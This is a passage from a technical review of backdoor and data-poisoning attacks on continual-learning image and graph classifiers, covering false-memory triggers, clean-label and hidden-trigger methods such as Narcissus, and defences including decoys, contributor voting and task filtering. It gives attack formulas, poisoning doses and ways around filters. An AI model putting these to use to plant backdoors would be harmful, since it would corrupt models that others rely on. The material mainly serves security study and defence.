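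Guo and colleagues tested only the task-incremental setting, and their results may not hold in the class-incremental setting, where the latent task backdoor failed. On the sequence of 35 tasks, its success rate fell from 100% to 3% with one of the replay methods. But the same model's average clean accuracy was 39%, compared with 78% without poisoning. It had forgotten much of what it had learned, and a model that has forgotten its first task rarely predicts any of that task's labels, including the false one. The attack's success may therefore have fallen largely because the model forgot the label, and less because it forgot the trigger. The attack may also have adapted badly to graphs.

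BadGCL avoided both problems. In the same setting, its success rate was 98.7% after 35 tasks, and average clean accuracy was 77.9%. Task order made little difference in a separate 20-task test, where the average success rate stayed at 93% or above.

### Protection by association

Li and colleagues explain this durability by the relation between two losses on the first task. One measures error on clean inputs, and the other measures how far the model is from giving triggered inputs the false label. Call them L_clean and L_backdoor, and let the gap be

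Φ = L_backdoor − L_clean

A continual-learning method tries to keep L_clean low. If Φ also stays small, L_backdoor must remain low as well. When later training changes the parameters by Δ, the gap can grow by no more than

growth of Φ ≤ ‖g_backdoor − g_clean‖ · ‖Δ‖ + L · ‖Δ‖²

Each g is the gradient of one loss, the double bars denote length, and the constant L limits how fast the gradients can change. If the two gradients are similar, changes that preserve the clean task also preserve the backdoor. In an invented example with a change of length 0.5, the first term allows growth of at most 0.1 if the gradients differ by 0.2, and at most 2 if they differ by 4.

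The attacker in BadGCL shapes the trigger so that the gradients resemble each other. Li and colleagues say that the protection of old knowledge then also protects the backdoor. Their proof assumes that the method protects the first task, and it gives only an upper limit on how much the backdoor fades, so a large difference between the gradients allows fading but does not guarantee it.

This is a more precise version of the 2020 argument that EWC preserves misinformation along with knowledge. The graph experiments show that this can happen, but the eight existing attacks faded in systems that use the same kinds of protection. To survive, the misinformation has to be learned while the protection is in force and also depend on the parameters in much the same way as the clean task does.

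Li and colleagues also repeated the poisoned first task later in a sequence of 20 tasks, in place of the fifth, tenth or fifteenth, and the attack success rate rose each time. They interpret this as benign repetition strengthening the backdoor. It is unclear from their description whether the repeated data still contained the poisoned samples. If it did, the rise is to be expected, because the model was being poisoned again, but the result would still matter to a developer who reuses an old dataset without checking it.

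### Which false memories are likely to last?

How long a backdoor lasts seems to depend most on the attacker's power. The most durable backdoors come from experiments in which the attacker controlled the training of at least one task. The attacks closest to ordinary data poisoning weakened in both the image and the graph experiments. The attacker in the founding papers can only add data, so the backdoor will probably fade somewhat unless the particular data happen to protect the trigger.

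On MNIST, the black border may help the first layer keep its response to the frame, but the later layers lack this protection. Guo and colleagues measured how much each layer changed on split MNIST and found that, with EWC, the last of the three hidden layers changed most. If the faint frame loses its effect under EWC, it could plausibly happen in that layer.

Survival can also depend on whether later tasks include the false label's class. In a class-incremental sequence, a method that retains old classes poorly could stop predicting the false label even if the network still responds to the frame. The backdoors on graphs may have disappeared this way. This can't happen in the domain-incremental experiments on rotated MNIST, because every task contains 0s and the model therefore keeps using the false label.

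Under generative replay, a generator that reproduces the frame could refresh the backdoor at every later task. If the generator doesn't reproduce the frame, the backdoor gets no rehearsal while the parameters continue to change. This is plausible because a brightness of 0.03 is a small detail for a generator to reproduce.

Backdoors last longest in methods that give each task its own parameters. In Li and colleagues' test of one such method, BadGCL's success rate stayed at exactly 100%, because later tasks never changed the parameters that held the backdoor. The same separation should make a false memory harder to plant, and might prevent it entirely. Poison in the fifth task would train only that task's parameters, while the model would classify the first task's images using the first task's parameters.

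## How does this relate to clean-label and embedded-trigger backdoors?

Most research on backdoors concerns models that train once, on a single dataset. Some of the resulting attacks are harder to spot than the false-memory attack, because their poisoned samples carry correct labels or show no trigger. The attacks differ in whether the poisoned samples are correctly labeled and in where the trigger is placed.

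Whether a backdoor's trigger is visible is independent of whether the poisoned image is labeled correctly. An attacker can pair an invisible trigger with a plainly wrong label, or a visible trigger with a correct one. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) divides attacks by label into dirty-label and clean-label families. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023) divides them by trigger into universal, where the trigger is the same on every image, and sample-specific, where it varies with the image.

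The false-memory attack lays a faint universal trigger over the image and gives it a wrong label, so it is a dirty-label attack. Its closest relative is the blended attack that Chen and colleagues published in 2017. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, credit that work with first raising the visibility of triggers. It mixes a pattern t into an image x at a low strength m:

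x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

The frame adds brightness to the image instead of being mixed into it, but the idea is much the same. The founding papers' main novelty is that the poison arrives in a later task.

### Who would notice a 7 labelled 0?

Umer and Polikar chose an imperceptible pattern "to make the attack undetectable", reasoning that an auditor could find a visible one by looking at the images. But an auditor who also checks the labels could find the poisoned images without seeing the pattern.

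On rotated MNIST, the attack on regularisation-based methods adds about 600 marked digits, all labelled 0, to a task with roughly 6,000 real 0s. About 9% of the images labelled 0 are then other digits (calculated). The poison makes up only 1% of the whole task, but someone who checks 20 random images labelled 0 has an 85% chance of finding at least one that is mislabelled.

The poisoned samples used against generative replay are also images from an old task. The last task of split CIFAR-10 is ships against trucks, if the classes are in their usual order, and the attacker adds about 100 cars labeled as ships. That task should contain no cars under any label. On class-incremental split MNIST, counting the labels would reveal the attack. The old images are harder to pick out on rotated MNIST, where they are upright digits among tilted ones and a small tilt looks like ordinary handwriting, but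 their labels are still wrong.

Umer and Polikar also argue that the attack is harder to detect when only one task contains poison. This is true if an auditor checks 100 random images from every task, because the chance of finding a poisoned one is 63% with one poisoned task and 98% with four (calculated). But a careful check of a poisoned task works equally well in both cases, because the task contains just as much poison.

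Software can pick out suspicious images for the auditor to inspect. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and measured its loss on 50,000 others, of which 100 were poisoned and mislabelled. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, compared with an average of 0.6 in a random 300 (calculated). The wrong labels cause the high loss, so a fainter trigger would hardly help the attacker avoid detection. In continual learning, clean images from a new task may also have a high loss if the trusted images all come from old tasks, so the developer would need a small trusted sample of the new task as well.

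These checks are useless if nobody carries them out, which is quite possible when a model learns automatically from a stream. The attacker must also be able to set the labels, which most work on backdoors assumes, according to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020). If outsiders contribute only images and the developer's own staff label them, a marked 7 gets the label 7, and training on it would weaken any link between the frame and the label 0.

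The frame's faintness matters most at test time, when images arrive without labels and a person inspecting them could notice the attack only by seeing the frame. It also helps hide the attack from someone who looks at training images without their labels, but it gives almost no protection if someone checks the labels.

### Why true labels make a backdoor harder to plant

The attacker could try to fix this by adding the frame to real 0s and leaving their labels unchanged. An auditor would find nothing wrong with these images, but the network would learn very little from them.

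In the earlier example, a marked 7 labelled 0 pushed up the score for 0 with a strength of 0.999, but a marked 0 that the model already recognises with 98% confidence pushes it up with a strength of only 0.02. The model can already predict the label from the digit's shape, so training hardly strengthens the weights under the frame.

Turner and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 with a visible trigger. When they added the trigger only to correctly labelled images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for just one of the ten classes, even with 1,250 of a class's 5,000 images poisoned. With mislabelled images, about 75 were enough for a very effective attack.

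*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) directly compared true and wrong labels, using 25 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Trigger | Wrong labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 88.12% | 2.60% |
| Blended pattern | 77.99% | 1.40% |

The blended pattern is the closest match to the faint frame, but it changed pixels by up to 51 of 255 levels, while the frame changes pixels in photographs by about 2.5. The frame would therefore probably fail on correctly labelled photographs at doses close to those in the founding papers. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) similarly concludes that clean-label attacks in general need more poison and succeed less often.

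### How clean-label attacks get around this

Turner and colleagues made the poisoned images harder to classify by slightly disturbing real images from the false label's class, so that a network would tend to mistake them for something else. They then added the trigger and kept the original label. In an invented example, a network might give a disturbed 0 a 90% probability of being a 6, even though it still looks like a 0 to a person. The push towards the label 0 is then large again, and the trigger is the easiest feature for training to use, so the image has much the same effect on the network as a mislabelled one.

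They disturbed the images in two ways. One method added a small adversarial change, of the kind used in evasion attacks, computed from a separately trained model. The other used a generative model to move each image part of the way towards another class. The adversarial version exceeded 50% success on half of the CIFAR-10 classes with only 75 poisoned images. During training, the network classified the poisoned images correctly, but its loss on them without the trigger stayed high, so it had evidently learned to rely on the trigger.

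When Turner and colleagues added random noise to the poisoned images, a little helped the attack but a lot made it ineffective. They suggest that if an image has no other clear features, a weak link between trigger and label is enough to classify it. But a link that weak cannot override the clear features of an ordinary test image. A false memory would face the same difficulty, since its trigger has to override a class that the model already recognises.

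This attacker needs data from several classes, and in the main experiments also knows the network's design and training procedure. The attack still worked, but less well, when Turner and colleagues prepared the images with a different network and dataset.

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the trigger out of the training data. The victim in their attack takes a trained network and retrains its last layer on a new problem. The earlier layers turn each image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer classifies the image from those numbers alone.

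In one of their examples, the attacker wants the model to label coffeepots as Scottish deerhounds whenever a small patch is present. The attacker starts with a photograph t of a deerhound and changes it slightly, to get an image z whose features resemble those of a coffeepot with the patch, s′:

minimise ‖f(z) − f(s′)‖², with every pixel of z within ε of the same pixel in t

Here f gives the features of an image, and ε is small enough that z still looks like t, so an auditor sees a correctly labelled deerhound. But the last layer receives features close to those of a patched coffeepot, with the label "deerhound", and training moves the boundary between the classes to fit them. The patch itself first appears at test time.

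Saha and colleagues tested ten random pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, adding 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the same class. Accuracy on triggered images fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, while clean accuracy stayed at 98.2%. BadNets, which uses a visible patch and wrong labels, lowered accuracy on triggered images to 42.4%, so hiding the trigger barely weakened the attack. In a model with 20 classes, the attack succeeded on 69% of triggered images from one chosen class, but on only 31% when it was meant to work on every class. The attacker also needs the network that computes the features, or a good copy of it.

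Zeng and colleagues changed the trigger. Earlier attackers picked an arbitrary pattern, which the network had to learn to associate with the label. Narcissus computes a pattern that a network already treats as evidence for the false label's class. If y′ is the false label and the sum runs over examples x that truly belong to it, the trigger is the small pattern δ (delta) that minimises

Σ loss(f(x + δ), y′)

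Adding this pattern to a picture of a bird makes the network more certain that the picture shows a bird. Training on a few marked birds strengthens the association, and the pattern can then outweigh the features of a car or a ship. The attacker computes the pattern δ on a substitute model, trained on related public images and some examples of the false label's class. Unlike the other two clean-label attacks, Narcissus requires no training images from the remaining classes.

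With 25 poisoned bird images among the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 97.36%. With the same number of poisoned images, the label-consistent attack reached 3.21% and the hidden-trigger attack 4.87%. The comparison puts these older methods at a disadvantage because their inventors mostly tested them with more poisoned images, but the gap is still very large. On a collection of celebrity faces, the newer attack reached a success rate of 99.89% with three poisoned photographs out of 12,454.

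Narcissus is closer to an evasion attack than the faint frame is, because its pattern already counts as evidence for a class. Zeng and colleagues report a success rate of 0.44% for an unpoisoned model. If they measured that rate with the same trigger, nearly all of the effect comes from the poisoning.

These clean-label attackers focused on hiding their attacks in the training data and worried less about hiding them at test time. Turner and colleagues found that a fully visible trigger at test time greatly improved success. Zeng and colleagues also strengthened their trigger at test time, arguing that inputs to a running model receive less scrutiny than training data. Saha and colleagues thought it more important for a trigger to be easy to apply than hard to see. The attacks in the founding papers on false memory instead kept the trigger faint at test time but left wrong labels in the training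 data.

### What "embedded trigger" means

Researchers often use "embed" to mean planting any kind of trigger, and in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* it can mean tying the backdoor to particular neurons. In the narrower sense, an embedded trigger is part of the image's content or internal features rather than a visible overlay. The hidden-trigger attack is an extreme case because its training images contain the trigger's features but not the trigger itself. Three other methods hide the trigger in the pixels and use wrong labels.

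Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, hid a line of text in each image. A computer stores a brightness of 142 as the binary number 10001110. Changing the last digit to 1 gives 143, a difference people cannot see. The attacker converts the text to binary and writes it, one digit at a time, into the last digits of the image's brightness values. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 brightness values and can store 384 characters this way (calculated). Longer texts also use the second-last digits.

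The frame brightens every pixel it covers, whereas the text raises some pixel values and lowers others, depending on their original values. This makes the text fainter but also slower to learn. On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the images poisoned, the network needed 300 passes through the data to learn a text of 200 characters and only 11 to learn one of 600. A continual learner that trains briefly on each task might never learn the shorter text.

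*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) used a slight warp as the trigger. The attacker chooses one smooth pattern of small shifts and moves the pixels of every poisoned image accordingly, as if the picture were printed on stretched rubber. The attack success rate was close to 100% on four datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks still classified most images correctly under different random warps, so they had learned the attacker's particular warp. The trigger also worked on images that Nguyen and Tran displayed on a screen and photographed, a test that nobody has reported for the faint frame.

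When asked to tell warped images from clean ones, people misjudged 28.0% of them, compared with 2.6% to 7.7% for four older kinds of trigger. Guessing would give a 50% error rate, so "imperceptible" is an overstatement.

WaNet also has a very different threat model. Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker trains the model and gives it to the customer, who never sees the mislabelled images. In the false-memory attack, the victim trains the model and has the wrong labels in its own files. An invisible trigger therefore hides WaNet much better than it hides a false memory.

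A warp would also behave differently in a continual learner. On MNIST it leaves the black border black and changes only the area around the strokes. If the earlier derivation about black borders is right, EWC leaves the weights under the frame almost free to change but protects many of the weights that a warp would affect, so a false memory based on warping should be harder to plant and more likely to be disturbed by later digits.

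Li, Li and colleagues gave every image a different trigger. They call an attack sample-specific if, for any two different images xᵢ and xⱼ,

T(G(xᵢ)) ≠ T(G(xⱼ))

where G turns a clean image into a poisoned one and T picks out the trigger it contains. Their G is a network that hides a short string, such as the name of the false label, as faint noise across the whole picture. The noise depends on the picture, so no two poisoned images share a pattern that could simply be cut out and compared. As in the false-memory attack, the attacker only needs to alter training data, but the experiments poisoned 10% of it.

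This kind of trigger might not survive generative replay, because the generators in Kang and colleagues' experiments largely lost patterns that varied from image to image. The noise could still plant a backdoor in the task that contains it, but replay would probably not rehearse that backdoor later.

### What changes when the tasks arrive in sequence

A clean-label attack needs real images of the false label's class, and the current task may not contain any. In class-incremental split MNIST, an attacker who wants 1s classified as 0s would have to add correctly labelled 0s to a task of 8s and 9s, where they would be out of place. The attacker could choose 8 as the false label instead, but that would limit the attack to classes in the poisoned task.

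On rotated MNIST, every task contains 0s, so the false label is always available. But the model has trained on 0s since its first task and probably classifies many of them correctly even at a new angle. Correctly labelled 0s with a frame would therefore change the weights even less than they would in a new model, and the attacker would have to make them harder to classify, as Turner and colleagues did.

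In principle, the hidden-trigger method is better suited to planting a false memory. The attacker would use images of the target task only to compute features and would never add them to the training data. An auditor would see 8s labelled 8, in a task where 8s belong. This would eliminate the wrong labels and out-of-place images that expose the attack on generative replay.

Feature drift makes this difficult in continual learning. The attacker matches the features of one network at one moment, but a continual learner may change all its layers during the poisoned task and again afterwards. Saha and colleagues saw this effect on a small scale. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 50.4% when the victim retrained only the last layer to 64.6% when it retrained three layers from scratch, which means the attack was weaker.

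How much this matters probably depends on the continual learning method. On split MNIST, Guo and colleagues measured an average parameter change of 3.93 between tasks under EWC and 9.52 under the replay method A-GEM, so poison that depends on matching features should remain more effective under EWC. In five of the six methods they examined, the earlier layers changed more than the last one, which is bad for this attacker because a change in an early layer alters the features in every later layer. Drift might affect Narcissus less. Zeng and colleagues report that its trigger still works when the substitute model and the victim have different designs, which they attribute to the pattern depending mainly on the class itself.

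In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the clean-label backdoor that faded early was planted in the first task. Neither their experiment nor the founding papers address whether a clean-label trigger in a later task can change how a model classifies examples from an earlier task.

| Attack | Are the labels true? | Where is the trigger? | What could a person notice in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
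| BadNets | No | In a fixed, visible patch | The patch and the wrong label |
| False memory, 2020 | No | In a fixed grey square in the corner | The square and the wrong label |
| False memory, 2021 and 2022 | No | In a fixed, faint frame around the edge | The wrong label and, with generative replay, images from an old task |
| Steganographic text | No | In the last binary digits of the pixel values | The wrong label |
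| WaNet | No | In a fixed warp of the whole image | The wrong label, but only the attacker sees the data |
| Sample-specific noise | No | Across the whole image, different each time | The wrong label |
| Label-consistent | Yes | In a patch on an image that is hard to classify | The patch, unless it is faint, and slight distortions |
| Hidden-trigger | Yes | Only in the features of the training images | Very little |
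| Narcissus | Yes | In a faint computed pattern over the whole image | Perhaps some faint noise |

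## Can a defender find or remove a false memory?

Umer and Polikar published the attack with the faint frame in 2021 and named a defence as future work. Umer proposed one in his doctoral dissertation, *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2023), and a 2024 journal article with the same title also presents it. The defence aims to make the model classify triggered images correctly even after training on poisoned data. It doesn't search for the poisoned samples, though checking the labels of incoming images might expose them.

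### A visible decoy

Unlike the attacker, who keeps the trigger faint to hide it, the defender can use a clearly visible pattern. The defender picks one at random, called a decoy, and trains the model on images that carry it. Umer describes the decoy as the "stronger" pattern, which should overpower the attacker's "weaker" one. The defender does not need to know the target task, the false label, or the trigger's shape, size and position.

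In a simple version of the idea, which may differ from Umer's in its details, the defender copies some training images during each task, adds a white square to the copies and keeps their labels. The model learns to recognise a 7 with a square as a 7. At test time, the defender adds the same square to every incoming image, because the defender can't tell which ones carry the trigger. If the square influences the model more than the frame does, the model labels a framed 7 as a 7.

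It isn't obvious why the square should do so. In this version the square appears with every label, so it isn't evidence for any of them. Suppose a framed 7 scores 6 for the label 7 and 9 for the label 0 (invented figures). If the square adds 3 to both scores, the model still answers 0. The square helps only if it weakens the model's response to the frame. In the earlier example, the frame added 1.38 to the sum of a first-layer unit. If that sum was otherwise zero and the square lowers it by 2, the sum becomes −0.62 and the unit outputs zero.

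If the defender copies images at random from a task in which 1% are poisoned, about 1% of the copies carry the frame and the false label alongside the square. These copies train the model to give the false label in response to the trigger even when the decoy is present. Copying images from a small trusted collection would avoid the problem.

The dissertation and the article report that the defence considerably improves robustness on versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. They demonstrate it with generative replay and replay of stored images. They also describe the defence as independent of the continual-learning algorithm, but tests on replay methods are weak evidence that it works with EWC and related methods.

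The defence also relies on faint patterns having a weak effect on the network, which is not always the case. The frame covers so many pixels that its total effect on a unit can exceed that of a small white square, so a decoy may need to be large as well as bright. A random decoy might also fail to overpower a computed pattern like that of Narcissus, which is faint in the training data but already counts as evidence for the false label.

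If an attacker uses a bold trigger, the decoy is no longer clearly the stronger pattern. But a person looking through the images could spot a bold trigger, so the decoy and ordinary inspection complement each other to some extent.

The decoy can also reduce clean accuracy. In the simple version, the model has to recognise every class both with and without the square, and the square covers part of each test image. This does little harm in the black corner of an MNIST digit, but in a photograph the square may hide something useful. A fair measurement would compare an undefended model on clean images with a defended model on the same images with the decoy added, because testing the defended model without the decoy would understate the loss of accuracy.

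The model must also retain the decoy as it learns later tasks. Generative replay may preserve the decoy fairly well, since the generators in Kang and colleagues' experiments easily reproduced a fixed white square.

### Letting contributors outvote one another

If an attacker has slipped bad data into a collection, the collection must have at least two sources. *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (Dawson, Umer and Polikar, 2022) describes a defence that uses this fact and ignores triggers. The defender records which contributor supplied each image. Contributors can remain anonymous, as long as the record keeps their contributions separate.

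The defender then trains one model per contributor, using that contributor's labelled images and everyone else's images without their labels. All the models classify each new image, and a voting procedure combines their answers. An attacker who supplies 7s with a trigger and the label 0 can corrupt the model trained on those labels, but the others are trained without them. The other models may also learn to resist the trigger, because a method that guesses labels for the unlabelled images will probably label a marked 7 as a 7.

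Dawson and colleagues tested this with five contributors, including one to three attackers. Each attacker supplied 10% of the data, added a visible trigger to all of it and gave every image the same false label. The table shows average accuracy (%) over five runs with one attacker. GTSRB is the collection of German traffic signs.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, clean images | Ordinary training, triggered images | Contributor-aware, clean images | Contributor-aware, triggered images |
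|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0 | 9.8 | 97.6 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3 | 12.3 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| GTSRB | 93.5 | 0.5 | 98.1 | 97.6 |

Clean accuracy appears to improve on the two harder datasets, but the defended models had a different design and training method from the undefended ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much the defence lowers clean accuracy.

With three attackers and two honest contributors, accuracy on triggered images was still between 92.5% and 97.0%. The honest contributors could outvote the attackers because each attacker had a different trigger and a different false label, which split the attackers' votes. On MNIST, the corrupted models might label a 5 as 0, 7 and 4, while the two honest models both label it 5, so 5 gets the most votes. Three attackers who shared a trigger and a false label would have had a majority, and one person with three accounts could get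 the same majority.

The attackers in this experiment were also unusually crude. All of an attacker's images had the same label, so a model trained on them would probably give that answer to everything, with or without a trigger. The experiment therefore shows mainly that the vote still works when a few models are useless. An attacker who poisons 1% of an otherwise honest contribution would produce a corrupted model that is still usually right. A procedure that favors reliable models would give this one more weight, though four models from honest contributors should still outvote it.

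The experiments did not involve continual learning, but a developer could keep one continual learner per contributor and update each as new tasks arrive, using several times as much computation. A false memory planted by one contributor would then affect only one learner's vote. This works only if several contributors supply data for each task. If a task's data comes from a single source, there are no other labels to correct the false ones.

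### Filtering each task before the model learns it

Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, designed a defence specifically for continual learners. A large network, already trained on other photographs and then frozen, turns each image into a list of features. For each task, the system adds a small classifier called an expert and freezes it once the task is over. Before an expert trains, the system filters the new data in several steps:

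1. It sets aside any image whose label doesn't belong to the current task.
2. It splits the remaining images of each class into two groups with similar features. The tighter group becomes suspect, on the theory that a shared trigger makes poisoned images resemble each other. If the groups are nearly equal in size and the class isn't unusually large, the system keeps the whole class.
3. The expert trains on the images that remain.
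4. The most confident expert proposes a new label for each suspect image. The system takes the image back with that label if it fits the class closely enough, and the expert then trains on the enlarged set.

At test time, the system finds the class average closest to the image's features and uses the expert that learned that class.

The fit in the fourth step is a comparison of gradients, but it amounts to a comparison of features. For the part of the classifier that scores a given label,

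gradient = (p − 1) · h

where p is the probability of that label and h the list of numbers entering the classifier. Lin and colleagues compare only the direction of two such gradients. The factor p − 1 is negative for both and changes only their length, so it cancels out. What remains is whether the image's features point in the same direction as the class average. Lin and colleagues allude to this cancellation and recommend comparing both measures on identical features.

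They poisoned 5% of every task and tried three attacks, all with wrong labels. The attacks were BadNets with a small white patch, the latent task backdoor, and CBACL, which blended a pattern into the image at 20% strength. The table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, both in per cent, after the last task. Tiny-ImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy without poison | BadNets | Latent task backdoor | CBACL |
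|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 99.30 | 99.10 / 0.37 | 99.02 / 0.31 | 99.17 / 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 93.20 | 90.94 / 0.07 | 92.15 / 0.12 | 91.50 / 0.45 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 tasks | 93.45 | 91.19 / 0.15 | 92.05 / 1.20 | 91.80 / 0.50 |

Each figure comes from a single run, and an attack's success rate can be low for reasons other than a defence. BadNets succeeded 0.84% of the time on CIFAR-100 against ER-ACE, an ordinary replay method without protection, but 52% of the time on CIFAR-10.

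A separate three-run experiment is more convincing because it compares the same system with and without the filter. Against BadNets on CIFAR-100, the unfiltered system had 89.9% clean accuracy and a 27.5% attack success rate. With the full defence, clean accuracy was 91.2% and the attack success rate was 0.08%.

It is less clear how much taking back suspect images helps. In one series of tests, it raised clean accuracy from 62% to 91%. But in the experiment with three runs, the system reached 91.4% without this step, slightly more than with it. That experiment chose experts by their distance from class averages, while the series of tests did not at that stage, so a good choice of expert may make taking images back unnecessary.

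### Would the filter catch the faint frame?

The first step alone may explain much of the success. Lin and colleagues used class-incremental sequences, in which each class belongs to one task. In one of their diagnostic experiments on CIFAR-10, all the poisoned images had the label 0, which is valid only in the first of the five tasks. A simple check of the labels would therefore find every poisoned image in the other four. If the main experiments also used one false label throughout, the same check would work in nine of the ten CIFAR-100 tasks and nineteen of the twenty Tiny-ImageNet tasks.

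The same check would catch the false-memory attack on class-incremental split MNIST but not on rotated MNIST with a fixed label set, because 0 is a valid label in every task there.

The result would then depend on the second step. The images labelled 0 would include about 6,000 real 0s and 600 framed digits from the other nine classes. The feature network never trained on the frame, so 0.03 of extra brightness may hardly affect its output. If so, the framed 1s, 4s and 7s would have little in common, and the real 0s could well form the tighter group. The system would then treat the real 0s as suspect and keep the poison. Nobody appears to have tried this, but if this reasoning holds, the filter suits poison from one or two classes better than from nine.

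Lin and colleagues prove that the second step works if the clean and poisoned images of a class form well-separated clusters, but the frame may not meet this condition. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may fail against subtler triggers whose features stay close to those of clean images, or against attackers who adapt to it.

Poison is also harder for a defender to find at doses below 5%. *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (2023) tested eleven continual-learning methods, with poison in either the first or the last task. The trigger also caused errors on earlier and later tasks, even when only 0.1% of the samples were poisoned. That experiment counted any wrong label as a success, which is easier to achieve than a false memory. Still, at 0.1%, someone who checks 100 random images has less than a 10% chance of finding a poisoned one, compared with 63% at the 1% used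 in the founding papers (calculated).

### Defences built for ordinary models

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) describes a detector that looks for a faint pattern that an attacker adds to an image's pixels to produce a single false label, and tries to recover that pattern. The paper also notes that such faint patterns had evaded several earlier defences that worked well against visible ones.

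The detector needs clean, labelled images from every class. This requirement is easy to meet for a model that trains once, but a continual learner normally no longer has data from its old tasks. The developer could set aside a few images from each task, or use synthetic ones from a replay generator if their labels are reliable. Images from the current task alone might be enough on rotated MNIST, since the trigger works on every rotation that shares those labels.

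Two other general-purpose defences are SentiNet, which looks for a small region that determines the label of a test image, and I-BAU, which searches for changes that fool a trained model and then retrains the model to resist them. The attacks in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* evaded both. Those attackers controlled the loss calculation or the training of a whole task, so an attacker who only supplies data might not evade them. However, SentiNet seems poorly suited to detecting the frame, which covers 59% of an MNIST image.

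### Which attacks can a defence provably withstand?

Hu and Duan (2026) study this question mathematically for regularisation-based methods in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their model learns T tasks in turn. At each task it minimises the loss on the current data plus a penalty for changing the parameters, as online EWC does, though the theory also allows penalties on combinations of parameters. The defender chooses the strength of the penalties. The attacker knows the current model and data, and alters the training set.

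The attacker and defender compete over excess risk, which is the model's expected loss over all tasks minus the lowest loss that any single set of parameters could achieve on them. A defence succeeds if excess risk provably converges as the model learns more tasks.

Hu and Duan classify attacks in three ways. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the total number of tasks, T, as when every tenth task is poisoned, and infrequent if that number stays fixed. It is unbounded if the permitted size of each alteration grows at least in proportion to T. It is shifted if the alterations have a nonzero average, as when every image is brightened. Random noise that brightens and darkens equally is not a shift because it averages to zero.

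| How often? | How large? | Shifted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Convergence with a detector |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Fast convergence with suitable penalties |

The abstract's claim that "no defense succeeds" in the frequent, unbounded case is broader than the theorem, which shows that for some problems no choice of penalties can guarantee convergence. The theorem does not rule out success on other problems or with other kinds of defence.

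For infrequent attacks, the proposed detector measures how far the parameters move during training. A large movement can mean either that the current task is poisoned or that a clean task is undoing earlier damage, so the detector combines the last two movements in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. If it flags a task, the system makes the penalty so large that the model effectively skips that task. For frequent, bounded noise, the defender chooses penalties that make the model less sensitive to the features the noise affects most.

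These guarantees do not carry over to backdoors. Excess risk depends only on ordinary inputs, which do not include images with a trigger, so a model can have zero excess risk and still misclassify images that contain the frame. The detector could also miss the poisoned task, since planting a backdoor may move the model much less than ruining clean accuracy would.

The negative results don't transfer directly either. The attack is shifted, because the frame always brightens pixels and the attacker always changes labels to 0. If it occurred in a fixed share of all tasks, it would belong in the first row of the table, where no guarantee is possible. But that guarantee concerns clean accuracy, which the frame barely affects. The distinction between frequent and infrequent attacks also has no clear meaning with only five tasks, because it describes what happens as T grows.

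Part of the reasoning behind the theorem does apply. Hu and Duan explain that a malicious shift can be statistically indistinguishable from a legitimate change between tasks. Suppose a new batch of 0s comes from a scanner that leaves a faint border. The link between border and label is then real, and a good learner might pick it up. Without outside information, such as a few trusted labels, a defender may not be able to tell which links an attacker planted.

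### Can forgetting serve as a cure?

Ordinary backdoors often fade as a model learns new tasks, so a defender might keep training on clean data. The 2019 paper on detection assumes that such retraining removes a backdoor. But it also assumes that the defender has clean images from all classes, and a continual learner usually has only images from the current task.

Fine-tuning, one of the defences Lin and colleagues compared, left attack success rates of 19% to 41% on CIFAR-10 and 1.5% to 36% on CIFAR-100, with clean accuracy of 74% to 80%. On CIFAR-10, the replay method DER, with no special defence, had higher clean accuracy than fine-tuning and a lower attack success rate for two of the three attacks. These results come from single runs and do not show each model before and after fine-tuning, but they give little reason to rely on fine-tuning as a defence.

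If the earlier derivation about black borders is right, further training on clean MNIST digits would also leave the frame's first-layer weights almost unchanged, and weight decay would be a more direct remedy.

A backdoor is difficult to remove from a continual learner because the learner protects false memories along with correct ones. After the poisoned task, the parameter values that EWC stores include the backdoor. Changing an important parameter to disable the trigger then adds a penalty without reducing the loss on clean images. Lowering λ, the weight on that penalty, makes the backdoor easier to remove, but it also makes the model more likely to forget what it learned correctly.

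Other methods have similar problems. Lin and colleagues point out that replaying poisoned examples from memory can keep reinforcing the backdoor, and that an expert that learned a backdoor keeps it once the system freezes its parameters. *Adversarial Robust Memory Based Continual Learner* (2025) reports a comparable conflict for another threat, where training a continual learner to resist adversarial examples makes it forget more of what it knew about clean data.

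If the defender knows the trigger, this conflict should be much milder. Adding the frame to correctly labelled images trains the model to ignore it, and training on clean images at the same time limits the damage to other knowledge. This is another reason to try to recover the trigger.

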